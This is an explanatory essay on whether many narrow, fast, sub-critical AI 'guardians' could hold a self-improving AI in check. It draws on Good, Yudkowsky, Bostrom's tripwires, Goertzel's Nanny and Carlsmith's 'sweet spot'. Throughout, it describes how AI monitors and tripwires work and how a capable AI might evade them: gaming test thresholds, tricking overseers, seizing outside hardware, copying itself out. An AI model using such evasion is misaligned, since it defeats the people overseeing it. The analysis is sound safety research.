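# Narrow AI guardians: could many weaker systems keep a self-improving AI in check?

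## Self-improving AI, sub-critical systems and guardians

Narrow AI guardians are a proposed safeguard against an AI system that improves itself faster than people can follow. Many other AI systems would watch the developing one, each of them fast, good at only one kind of task, and unable to start runaway self-improvement of its own. A *guardian* here is an AI system that is meant to watch another AI process, the *subject*, and to raise an alarm or restrain it. No single text sets out the whole proposal. Parts of it appear in surveys, technical papers and forum posts, and their writers sometimes use the same words to mean different things, so the terms need defining first.

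### Good's argument and the speed of a takeoff

The worry behind the proposal goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a proviso that the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*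 (2014). Guardians would be a way to keep control without relying on the machine to be docile.

The process Good had in mind is now called *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement helps to produce the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, interprets "self" loosely, counting both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new successor. Ord's definition also covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI companies use AI for part of their research, but how far and how fast it will go remains an open question.

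The *takeoff* is the period in which recursive self-improvement carries AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is hard if it takes days or weeks and soft if it takes years, but writers have drawn the line between them in different places. Bugaj and Goertzel set the limit for a hard takeoff at months. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) adopted their distinction in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposed safeguards, but extended "hard" to cover anything up to a few years, arguing that even a few years might be too short for society to react.

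*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines a hard takeoff as one that leaves no opportunity for human intervention and a soft takeoff as one slow enough to permit it, without specifying a length of time. This definition is the most useful for thinking about guardians because it ties the speed of the takeoff to the speed of whoever has to respond. A takeoff over a weekend would be hard if a committee had to respond, but it might not be if software were checking the AI every second. Fast guardians are appealing largely because of that possibility.

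A soft takeoff can also turn hard. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe one that stays soft for ten years, long enough to create a false sense of security, until a breakthrough in hardware speeds it up. They say that reliance on human labour can mislead people in the same way. Automating half the work of AI research can at most double its pace while people still do the other half, but the pace can jump many times over once the human share shrinks to one per cent.

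### Sub-critical growth

Good's premises guarantee one round of improvement. Whether more rounds follow depends on how much further improvement each one brings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in this way. The reaction in a pile of uranium grows exponentially if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1, in which case the pile is called sub-critical.

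For AI, let k be the number of further improvements, of equal size, that one improvement leads to. A single improvement then brings k more, those bring k² more, and so on. When k is below 1 the whole series has a finite sum:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

With k = 0.5 the total is 2, so the original improvement leads to only one more improvement's worth of gains before the process stops. With k = 0.9 the total is 10, and with k = 0.99 it is 100. At k = 1 each improvement leads to exactly one more, so the total grows without limit but at a steady rate per round. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last. A *sub-critical* system is one whose improvements each lead to less than one further improvement of equal size, so its growth dies out. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who saw the key issue as a "proportionality thesis",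 which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That thesis puts k at exactly 1.

Near the threshold, small differences in k have large effects, but these take a long time to show. After ten rounds, counting the original improvement as the first round, a system at k = 0.99 has made about 9.6 improvements and one at k = 1.01 has made about 10.5. Any realistic measurement of AI ability would miss that difference. After five hundred rounds, the first system has almost stopped improving, with a total of about 99 improvements, while the second has made more than 14,000.

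Yudkowsky sorts the possible futures by the value of k. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". The argument for this outcome is that many problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so the returns on reinvested effort shrink to nothing. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which AI speeds up the world economy much as earlier technologies did, but to a greater degree, and people have some chance to react. If k is well above 1, the result is an "explosion", in which an AI improves its own software or gets far more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

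Yudkowsky expected the explosion for a reason he gave in an earlier blog post, *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He argued that once a system's output feeds back into its ability to improve, the process should either peter out or race away, and that only an improbably exact law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace comfortable for humans. A reader objected in the comments that the post's equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, works for any value of m, however small, and so marks no boundary between slow and fast. The objection seems right about the equation. It doesn't affect the threshold at k = 1, but it does mean that we can infer little about how fast a system will improve from the fact that it has crossed that threshold.

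Enrico Fermi's first working pile, in Chicago in December 1942, illustrates the same point. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge with a delay, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew about the delay, drew out the control rod in small steps, and shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes.

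The two cases differ in how long one trip around the loop takes. Ord calls this the generation time and argues that discussions of AI growth have neglected it. For AI it depends on the kind of improvement, ranging from seconds to rewrite the software scaffolding around a model, to months to design a better way of training one, to decades to develop the successor to today's chip-making machines. The value of k alone does not reflect these differences. A guardian that needs an hour to respond could keep up with a subject whose k is well above 1 if each generation takes a month, but not with one whose k is 1.01 if each generation takes a second.

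The value of k also does not measure how large each improvement is. A hundred improvements of one per cent each make a system 2.7 times as capable as the original, while a hundred improvements of ten per cent each make it nearly fourteen thousand times as capable. Both systems have k = 0.99 and are sub-critical, so a sub-critical system is not necessarily harmless. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up of AI research, without an explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

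The assumption most likely to fail is that k stays constant, since it can fall. *Why AI may not FOOM*, a forum post arguing against an intelligence explosion, observes that a program already running at 25 per cent of the best possible efficiency can double that figure only twice. Suppose k starts at 1.2, which is super-critical, and loses a fifth of its value each round. The process then ends after about 5.2 improvements, fewer than a constant k of 0.9 would produce.

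The value of k can also rise. *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes a "crossover" after which the AI itself does much of the work of improvement, so that each gain feeds the next more strongly. *Hard Takeoff* describes a cruder route. An AI is improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, but then it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Every later improvement runs on far more hardware, so it leads to more improvements, just as extra uranium gives each neutron more atoms to hit. If k instead rises gradually, starting at 0.9 and growing by 2% a round, each of the next six rounds yields less than the one before, as in a process that is dying out, but each round from the seventh onwards yields more.

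Ord shows that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes the shape of the growth curve in advance. Watching a system for a while therefore gives limited evidence about whether it is sub-critical, but not enough to certify it without that assumption.

Yudkowsky used the pile as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy, and pointed out where the comparison fails most badly. Uranium bricks do not push out a neutron-absorbing rod inserted among them, but a capable AI with goals of its own might resist control. Guardians are meant to do the job of the rod.

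### Narrow, fast and sub-critical

Under the proposal, a guardian must be narrow, fast and sub-critical. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two, so they can't be summarized as "too limited to be dangerous".

*Narrow AI* is competent at one kind of task. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast it with artificial general intelligence, which would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones, though they admit the real difference may be less clean. Barrett and Baum's model includes a "self-improvement specialist", an idea they draw from Bostrom. This AI is below human level in most respects but has a particular talent for coding and AI research. It is narrow, and also slow if each round of self-improvement takes months, but it could still start a takeoff. So narrowness doesn't protect against a system whose one strength is AI research.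 This is a problem for the proposal, because a guardian that has to judge changes to an AI's training code may need much of the same talent.

A system can also be sub-critical without being narrow or fast. One example is a general AI that thinks at a human pace in Sotala and Yampolskiy's "capped intelligence" scenario, where something holds every general AI at roughly the human level. A self-improving AI in the middle of a hard takeoff is fast but neither narrow nor sub-critical.

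Even a system with all three properties can do damage. Automated trading programs, which were very narrow systems, contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. The Slammer worm, a piece of malicious code that copied itself, infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Each copy was no better than the last, so the worm's k for improvements was zero.

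The factor k also depends on a system's circumstances, not just on the system itself. A language model that screens transcripts and has no way to alter itself is sub-critical. The same model may not be sub-critical if it is given a large cluster of computers and the task of training a better model. A thousand systems that are each sub-critical alone also may not stay sub-critical when they work together.

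Most AI monitors in use today are general language models that read what another model has written or done and flag whatever looks wrong. They are fast by human standards but not narrow, and they stay sub-critical largely because of how their operators deploy them. The proposed guardian would be sub-critical because it lacked the ability to be anything else. Evidence from current monitors therefore bears on the proposal only indirectly, because a general model's success at spotting trouble does not show that a narrow one would succeed.

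### Guarding one project and guarding the world

A guardian might watch a single project whose owners have installed it, or it might do the very different job of searching the world for undeclared projects.

The owners of a known project can give the guardians access to the subject's code, training records and use of computing power, as well as the means to pause a run. The guardians don't have to search for the project, and they can learn what its normal activity looks like. The main weakness is that the owners may not be willing to install the guardians or keep them switched on.

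A guardian of the world would have to find a self-improving AI before it could watch it, probably on machines whose owners object, and then act against people who never agreed to be guarded. Barrett and Baum's closest category is "AI enforcement", in which one or more AIs prevent others from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity. They distinguish this from confinement, which means restrictions built into an AI's own hardware or software, and they note that the enforcing AIs must be motivated and able to stop the others. They add that more intelligent AIs may tend to make better enforcers, which is a reason not to use weak ones. They also repeat Sotala and Yampolskiy's warning that human review boards can overlook secret projects. Guardians installed only in declared projects would miss them too.

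Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a full solution must not only make some advanced AIs safe but also keep most or nearly all of the others from doing considerable harm. A soft takeoff, though easier in other ways, makes this second task harder because it gives such systems time to spread through the economy. Even if guardians worked perfectly in every laboratory that wanted them, AIs built elsewhere could still do considerable harm.

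There are three views on guardians. The first is that many fast, narrow guardians could keep a takeoff in check. The second is that they would only delay it, as would a tripwire, an automatic test that shuts a system down when it shows a specified sign of danger. The third is that they would fail. The views differ on five questions: whether guardians could act before the process outpaces them, whether a narrow system could recognise dangerous self-improvement, how much weaker a guardian can be than the system it monitors, whether many guardians protect better than one, and what guardians could do after an alarm and under whose control.

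## The view that many fast, narrow guardians could hold a takeoff in check

On the hopeful view, guardians only need to notice that an AI is improving itself too fast, or acquiring computers that nobody gave it, and stop it within the next few rounds of improvement. They can do this without outthinking the AI or predicting what it will become. Between 2009 and 2019, several writers proposed systems that could do some or all of this job. The most ambitious proposal relies on a single, very capable guardian, and the case for many narrow ones arose partly from problems with that proposal.

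### From one strong guardian to many weak ones

Carl Shulman, the earliest of these writers, approached the idea through arms control. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) contrasts intelligent software with nuclear weapons, in part because a country can hide a software project more easily than a uranium plant. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Shulman suggested that narrow AIs and early general ones could analyse data from mass surveillance and wiretaps, making it easier to check that nobody was building something more advanced. These guardians would watch people and organisations rather than a running AI, and they could only inform a government. Shulman also imagined machines as treaty inspectors. A state could let them see all its secrets because they would be able to report only treaty violations.

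The search may be easier than it sounds. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that advanced research tends to need large investments, which even fairly light surveillance might pick up. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) counted about 200 chip factories in the world and put the number of large data centres, supercomputers and similar sites in the thousands. They guessed that roughly a hundred teams were working on AI, give or take a factor of ten, with about ten big companies doing most of the research. These figures are old now, but watching a list of sites is still a much smaller task than watching everybody's communications. Turchin and colleagues also note that a halt in publication can be a clue, as when German scientists stopped publishing on uranium in 1939, which hinted at work on a bomb.

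Other writers wanted a guardian that could act on what it found. The forum post *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement) was online by the end of 2010. It argued that an AI could do enormous harm even if its self-improvement ran into hard limits. In its example, which uses purely illustrative figures, today's supercomputers run at 10²⁰ operations a second and an AI stops improving at 10²⁵. Such an AI might still take over every car, satellite and factory that can receive a signal.

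The post's remedy was a "shield AI", whose main job would be to find and destroy any AI whose power was rising dangerously fast. It would value a world that stayed roughly as it was, and its instructions would forbid it from taking more than a set amount of each of several thousand kinds of resources. The writer thought this might be less risky than leaving matters to people who like to tinker, but didn't claim that anyone could prove such a system safe. The shield AI would itself have gone through a small burst of self-improvement, so it was not a sub-critical guardian. The writer also worried that if it came close to the upper limit of what an AI can be, it might be impossible to remove.

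In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel, who designs general AI systems, proposed a guardian with even wider powers. It would be a single AI, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would watch all technology, not just AI, and prevent any development that threatened its ability to do its job. Its built-in goals would include helping to end disease and scarcity, avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Strong inhibitions against changing its goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence would keep the Nanny itself from taking off, and Goertzel accepted that it therefore could not make itself dramatically smarter.

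Goertzel considered the objection that somebody might build something smarter than the Nanny before the Nanny noticed. He replied that the Nanny would be like an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. His reply depends on the Nanny being much cleverer than the people it watches, which also makes it hard to control. Turchin and colleagues cite Muehlhauser and Salamon's criticism that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. A designer who accepts the criticism can either divide the guardian's power among many systems or settle for a less intelligent guardian.

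*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) recommends a mutually supportive community of general AIs. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt discussed a network of such AIs that would monitor the world, police other general AIs and keep any one of them from suddenly gaining excessive power. These guardians would be as capable as the AIs they watch, rather than narrow or weaker. The paper also recommends that the early rounds of self-improvement go fairly slowly, with a lot of human involvement, which would give any guardian more time to act.

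They doubted that a government ban would work, partly because AI researchers have no agreed test for telling narrow AI from general AI. A workshop of a dozen experts tried to produce such tests and reached no definite conclusion. A guardian assigned to look for "general AI" would have the same problem, which seems a good reason to have it look for particular changes and quantities instead.

The name "AI Guardians" comes from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who wanted ordinary AI products to obey the law. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) divided AI programs into operational ones, which drive cars or grant loans, and oversight ones, the guardians. They reasoned that an operational program keeps learning after its release, so nobody can test it once beforehand and assume it will stay the same. This reasoning applies even more strongly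 to a self-improving AI.

Between them, this article and the companion piece, Etzioni and Etzioni's *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), list a whole staff of guardians:

- An *interrogator* works out why something happened, such as a series of drone crashes, or whether a bank's program used medical data that somebody had obtained illegally.
- An *auditor* reviews decisions, for instance those of a hospital system that recommends treatments in intensive care.
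- A *monitor* rides along in a self-driving car and checks that the car does not learn to speed from the drivers around it.
- An *inspector* reviews security programs and follows up cases of unauthorised access.
- An *enforcer* acts in stages. If hackers keep breaking into a military contractor's computers, it first warns the contractor. If the contractor does nothing, it alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its clearance.
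- An *ethics bot* infers a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and passes them on to the machines that the person owns.

People would keep an off switch for all of these systems. The Etzionis did not design them for a takeoff. They found it "far from evident" that machines could develop a will to dominate their makers, and they wanted loose oversight because learning systems need room to learn. A car that learns to drive badly is also far easier to oversee than an AI that rewrites its own training code. The division of labour and the idea of an enforcer whose powers increase in steps carry over to the harder case.

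Turchin and colleagues applied narrow guardians to self-improving AI. They distinguish four levels of AI Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. The second is a large AI, built by an international project, that relies on stored knowledge rather than quick reasoning. The third, the "AI police", is a network of narrow AIs that controls whether self-improving AIs and other dangerous entities appear. Goertzel's Nanny is the most intelligent of the four, and in their view it raises the same control problems as any other strong AI. A weaker system might be able to control research while people could still control it.

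A narrow Nanny therefore uses data to compensate for its limited intelligence. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a data-driven guardian could consist of many opaque neural networks. Their opacity would stop the guardian from improving itself, and its size would keep it from leaking onto the internet. The opacity seems a weak safeguard, since companies routinely use further training to improve networks that nobody fully understands. Denying the guardian the means to retrain itself would be a better safeguard.

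An AI police would need instruments in every research centre able to build a self-improving AI, to detect early signs of danger. Intelligence agencies already do something similar, but the AI police's coverage would have to be complete. Gaps are most likely at the centre, because highly centralised systems tend not to see their own failings. A looser network in which the watchers are open to one another may work better. Whoever ran the police would also need the power to shut down forbidden research anywhere, which would have serious political drawbacks.

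Also in 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each a bounded tool that may be superhuman at its own job, with no single agent behind them all. Turchin and colleagues observe that some of these services could provide the surveillance needed to stop a rogue AI from appearing elsewhere, which makes narrow guardians look less like an addition from outside. As a primitive example of such a collection, they give Google's search, email and storage tools, which form one ecosystem without forming an agent. They also cite the writer Gwern's warning that tools face constant pressure to become agents, because agents are more efficient. If Gwern is right, keeping the services bounded would take effort even if they never colluded.

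### The shared argument

These proposals differ on how clever a guardian should be and how much power it should have, but the reasons for them overlap enough to form one argument.

The argument for this view starts with speed. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* says that "no mortal can monitor these changes, let alone in real time". According to Etzioni and Etzioni, an AI guardian needs a tiny fraction of the time and resources that a person would need for the same oversight, and it does not get tired. Goertzel expects people to fall further behind as technology advances. Only a machine could respond within minutes to a change in the AI being watched. This is a strong argument against relying on people alone, though it doesn't show that the machines would be fast enough.

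The second step is that checking can be easier than inventing. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take a computer years, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* gives the example of a circuit breaker, which reliably protects a house's wiring and appliances though it is far less sophisticated than they are. A breaker responds to the current and doesn't need to identify the faulty appliance. Similarly, a guardian could count the chips in use or time the gaps between new versions without understanding how the subject had improved itself. The comparison works best for dangers that can be measured. It gives little reason to think that a simple device could judge whether a new training method is dangerous.

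The Etzionis say that guardians have no motives or interests of their own. They were thinking of privacy and trade secrets, where an AI auditor has no use for what it reads. This would matter more in a takeoff. A detector that can only output a number gains nothing if the AI it monitors escapes, and it cannot take over in that AI's place.

Goertzel had a harder case to make on this point, because the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems in general will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that the argument applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have no such rivals. Defenders of a narrow guardian can avoid that dispute as long as the guardian really is narrow, because a system that doesn't make plans can't plan to seize resources or power. This is probably the biggest advantage of narrow guardians over the Nanny.

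Each narrow guardian misses whatever lies outside its own task, so many are needed. Turchin and colleagues compare a net of AIs to the immune system, which defends the body at several levels against the unlimited growth of a single cancerous cell. They were writing about superhuman AIs, whose combined intelligence would exceed that of any one rogue for some time after it broke away. That part of the comparison fails for narrow detectors, because even a thousand of them do not add up to a great intelligence. They can still provide coverage, with one monitoring the network, another the chips and a third the code.

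Turchin and colleagues add that a net of AIs could control the easy routes to growth, such as buying hardware or taking over computers on the internet, and so slow a rogue down. This suggests a more exact version of the hopeful view. Let k again be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, and suppose that guardians block a share b of all improvements before they take effect. Each improvement that gets through then leads to only k(1 − b) others that get through, and the growth dies out when

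k(1 − b) < 1, which is the same as b > 1 − 1/k

For a subject with k = 1.2, the guardians need to block just over a sixth of the improvements. If they block a quarter, k falls to 0.9 and the process ends after about ten improvements in total. With k = 2 they must block more than half, and with k = 10 more than nine tenths. So guardians with a mediocre detection rate could turn a slightly super-critical process into a sub-critical one, as control rods do in a nuclear reactor.

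The calculation generously assumes that the guardians act before the next round begins and that the improvements they miss are no more fruitful than the ones they catch. If a subject's least visible improvements were also its best, it would need much tighter guarding than the formula suggests.

The last part of the argument is that guardians should be judged against the alternatives, so they could fail sometimes and still be worth having. Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that people will be less and less able to monitor it, and that a Nanny is much easier to build than a superhuman AI that stays friendly while it rewrites itself. He did not claim that the Nanny would be free of risk. The shield AI post makes a similar argument. Narrow guardians compare well because they are easier to build than a Nanny, but they would compare less well if their presence encouraged a company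 to run a subject that it would otherwise have left switched off.

### An illustrative arrangement around a research cluster

None of these writers sets out a working system for guarding a single project. The illustration below combines their proposals with invented numbers. A company runs an AI that does AI research on a cluster of 10,000 chips. The company has agreed to the guardians, so they don't have to search for anything.

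First, the sensors record how many chips each job uses, what passes in and out over the network, every change to the training code, and the test scores of each new version of the AI. They write to a log that the AI can't edit.

Four detectors read the log, each with access to only one part. A chip counter compares the computing power in use with the amount people have approved. A network monitor looks for attempts to copy the AI elsewhere or to rent outside computers. A code auditor checks that each change has an approved purpose and does not alter the sensors. A pace detector measures how much better each new version is and how long it took to arrive, and looks for accelerating gains.

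Separate teams build the detectors by different methods. Like Shulman's treaty inspectors, the detectors can transmit very little, in this case only "normal" or "alarm". They cannot retrain themselves, so the company's staff update them. These updates would have to be regular, because the Etzionis expect guardians to need more intelligence as the programs they oversee improve.

A simple rule combines the alarms in stages, like those of the Etzionis' enforcer. One alarm holds back the newest version of the AI until a person has looked at it, while other work goes on. Two alarms within a day pause the whole cluster. The network monitor can trigger a pause on its own, because nobody can undo a copy's escape. A detector that stops reporting also counts as an alarm.

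The pause automatically saves the state of every job and switches off the chips, with no judgement involved. Only people can switch the chips back on. The guardians cannot delete the subject, alter it or act outside the building, so they have far less power than the shield AI or the Nanny would have.

Suppose the subject normally produces one improvement a week. At midnight on Friday it finds a way to produce one every six hours. The pace detector doesn't respond to the first two short gaps, which could be chance, but it raises an alarm at the third, at six on Saturday evening, so the third new version never goes into use. An hour later the subject starts a job on another team's chips. The chip counter raises the second alarm, and the cluster pauses within seconds. By then two fast improvements have taken effect. Without the guardians, there would have been at least eight by the time an engineer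 arrived on Monday morning.

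## The view that guardians would only buy time

When the engineer arrives on Monday, the guardians have worked as designed and the cluster has stopped. The AI had learned to improve itself twenty-eight times faster than it did the week before. It is no safer than it was on Saturday, and the company still wants to use it. People who hold the middle view accept that guardians could produce such a pause, perhaps several times, but doubt that they could keep doing so as the AI grew more capable. They therefore think the value of the pause depends on what people do before the restart.

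### Bostrom's tripwires

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides the ways of controlling an AI into limits on what it can do and efforts to shape what it wants. Tripwires are a limit on what it can do. So are boxing, which cuts the AI off from the outside world, and stunting, which gives it slow hardware or little data. In a 2014 summary of the chapter for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher describes three kinds of tripwire:

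- A *behavioural* tripwire is a set of detectors around a boxed AI that look for attempts to get out, such as radio signals that the AI makes by moving electrons around in its own processor.
- An *ability* tripwire is a regular test. It trips if the AI shows a new skill, improves at an old one too quickly or comes close to a set threshold.
- A *content* tripwire monitors the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, for instance in how it represents its final goals.

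In the research cluster, the network monitor is a behavioural tripwire and the pace detector is an ability tripwire. Bostrom's versions are stricter, because crossing one ends the project. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, notes in *Superintelligence 13* (2014) that his tests run without the AI's knowledge, and that developers can add "honey pots", baits that tempt a badly behaved AI to give itself away. Secrecy matters most for ability tests, because an AI that knows which score will trigger a shutdown can aim just below it.

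Bostrom thought tripwires were useful during development, particularly alongside other methods, but he had two reservations. An advanced AI might subvert a tripwire in a way nobody foresaw. Developers might also lose patience with a tripwire that kept stopping their work, and weaken it themselves. The second failure requires no cleverness from the AI. If a test halts a project ten times and the engineers find nothing wrong each time, they will probably raise the threshold.

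Bostrom treated all such limits as a supplement to shaping the AI's goals, because a limit doesn't change how the AI would behave if the limit failed. In Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he says that limits could help in the early stages but that nobody should count on them to contain a superintelligent AI, even briefly, since it might, for example, trick the people guarding it. Stunting is also hard to get right, because an AI stunted too much is just ordinary software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicaps. According to *Superintelligence 14*, Bostrom advised looking for the set of methods that best fits the situation rather than a single best method.

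The word "tripwire" has since acquired a looser meaning. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for an AI ability that, once reached, commits the developer to having particular protections in place. Unlike Bostrom's tripwire, which shuts the AI down, this kind relies on the company to keep its promise.

### A stalled AI and its rivals

Grace's main criticism is that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. They don't let anyone safely use it at full capacity, and sooner or later someone less careful builds an unconstrained AI that overtakes the controlled one. Grace therefore compares them to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better. But Grace adds that this might be too pessimistic. A controlled AI could be almost as useful as a trustworthy one if handled well, or it could at least help people reach a more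 stable situation.

A political scientist who commented on Grace's post complained that the other readers kept writing "we", as if everyone building AI would take the same precautions. The commenter pointed out that even within one country, security agencies compete with each other and keep secrets. A restrained AI can make this competition worse, because a leader who stops gives everyone else a chance to get ahead.

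Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to give in to that temptation. They suggest that officials who fear falling behind a rival might tolerate a ten per cent or greater risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors also doubt that the great powers would all pause when a test revealed a dangerous ability, because armies want some of those abilities, such as hacking. A rival's army could learn from a public alarm that the ability was within reach.

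Rivalry also limits how much time guardians inside a single project can buy. If a company is three months ahead and its guardians stop it for six, its nearest rival spends the last three months in the lead, possibly with no guardians. Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Unless the others stopped too, the leading company could pause for only about a few months before losing its lead.

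### Putting the subject to work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of what the time would be for. It describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI helps people build still better AI faster. In the safety loop, people use AI that is still safe to get better at developing AI safely, judging its risks and restraining it when necessary, which then lets them safely use more capable AI. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

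Guardians could do some of the jobs Carlsmith has in mind for AI, such as watching for rogue AIs and designing chips that report how people use them. But the most important job, research on making AI systems safe, would go to the most capable general AIs available. In a project with guardians, the most capable general AI would probably be the subject itself. The guardians would keep it from improving itself too fast while it worked on making its successors safe.

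Carlsmith calls the best period for this the "sweet spot". In this period, AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to do the work, but cannot yet disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Guardians are one of those countermeasures, so they can lengthen the sweet spot by raising the capability level at which it ends.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could help. Suppose that AIs become radically useful at level 100 and could overpower people at level 105 without guardians, or 110 with them. The guardians then extend the sweet spot from five months to ten if AI advances by one level a month, or from five days to ten if it advances by one level a day. If AIs could instead overpower people at level 95 without guardians, the same guardians would raise that level only to 100, leaving no sweet spot. A single scale is a simplification,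 as a commenter on the essay pointed out, since an AI may be brilliant at hacking and poor at safety research.

Carlsmith argues that if people can hold AI back for only a limited time, they should spend most of that time in the "sweet spot." If they paused earlier, they would get less help from AI, and if they paused later, they would be working with AIs that could already take over. The strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, learn to get useful work out of the AIs, and then get a lot of it. Carlsmith hopes that things will be "a lot better after that."

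Carlsmith is not sure that restraint runs out in this way. Early pauses might make later ones easier by giving people practice, and a company that develops AI as fast as it can while promising to stop just before it becomes dangerous deserves some suspicion. Another drawback of holding AI back is that the AIs doing the safety work stop improving too.

Past the sweet spot, people would depend on AIs choosing not to take over. In *Option control*, a companion essay, Carlsmith finds it "worryingly plausible", though not fully obvious, that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one. If that is right, narrow guardians stop working at some level of capability, and safety work has to be finished before the AI they guard against reaches it.

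### What monitoring AI-run research would need

Two policy papers from 2025 discuss what kind of monitoring a company would need once AIs did most of its research. Both treat monitoring as one layer among several.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. They call such a project "currently ill-advised" and think that people would probably lose control of it at full speed, even with today's best safeguards. For anyone who went ahead anyway, they suggest lie detectors that probe the AIs' internal processing for signs of deception. Forecasting AIs would estimate the chance that the safeguards will fail at the next breakthrough, and the researcher AIs would check each other's code and data for backdoors. People would review the work as a last resort, though thorough review would slow the project to human speed.

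These safeguards would have to improve as fast as the AIs they cover, so Hendrycks and colleagues want AIs to do research on the safeguards. That research uses computing power that could otherwise make the AIs more capable, which is one reason they expect competitive pressure to weaken the safeguards.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports what twenty experts broadly agreed on at a two-day workshop. Its monitoring recommendations apply by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. The paper defines this as the point at which giving up the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

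By then, they argue, a company should have tools that detect any serious misuse of computing power by its own AIs, such as an unauthorised training run or large amounts of computing devoted to getting around the safety measures. It should also have a plan to restrict the agents when something looks suspicious and shut them down if necessary. A narrow guardian such as the chip counter could do much of this.

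Other kinds of oversight require more than counting. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Hendrycks and colleagues would give AIs a larger role in checking other AIs. Clymer and colleagues' advice seems sounder for a company that has just had an alarm, because the AIs best able to explain the alarm may be copies of the AI that caused it.

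Clymer and colleagues also worry about "adaptation lag", in which safety measures and governments fall behind fast-changing AI abilities. They set a second threshold at the point where AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than a hundred times the computing power that leading developers use for training. They say that before that point, companies should be ready to tell their home governments promptly about any catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research. When they wrote, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track those companies used internally. A guardian's alarm inside a company would therefore have given a government no extra time unless the company passed it on.

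### Protection from AI that depends on AI

Cotra's argument starts by noting that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, software developers now need AI to find and fix security holes as fast as other people's AIs can discover them. In a February 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra added that people have repeatedly used a new technology to deal with the problems it created, and that those who imagine the problems in detail often fail to imagine the responses.

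Cotra says that the leading companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to play a growing part in their safety plans. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that powerful, aligned AI will be necessary "to protect against rogue agents in real time". Pachocki also warned against letting that need become "an excuse for recklessness".

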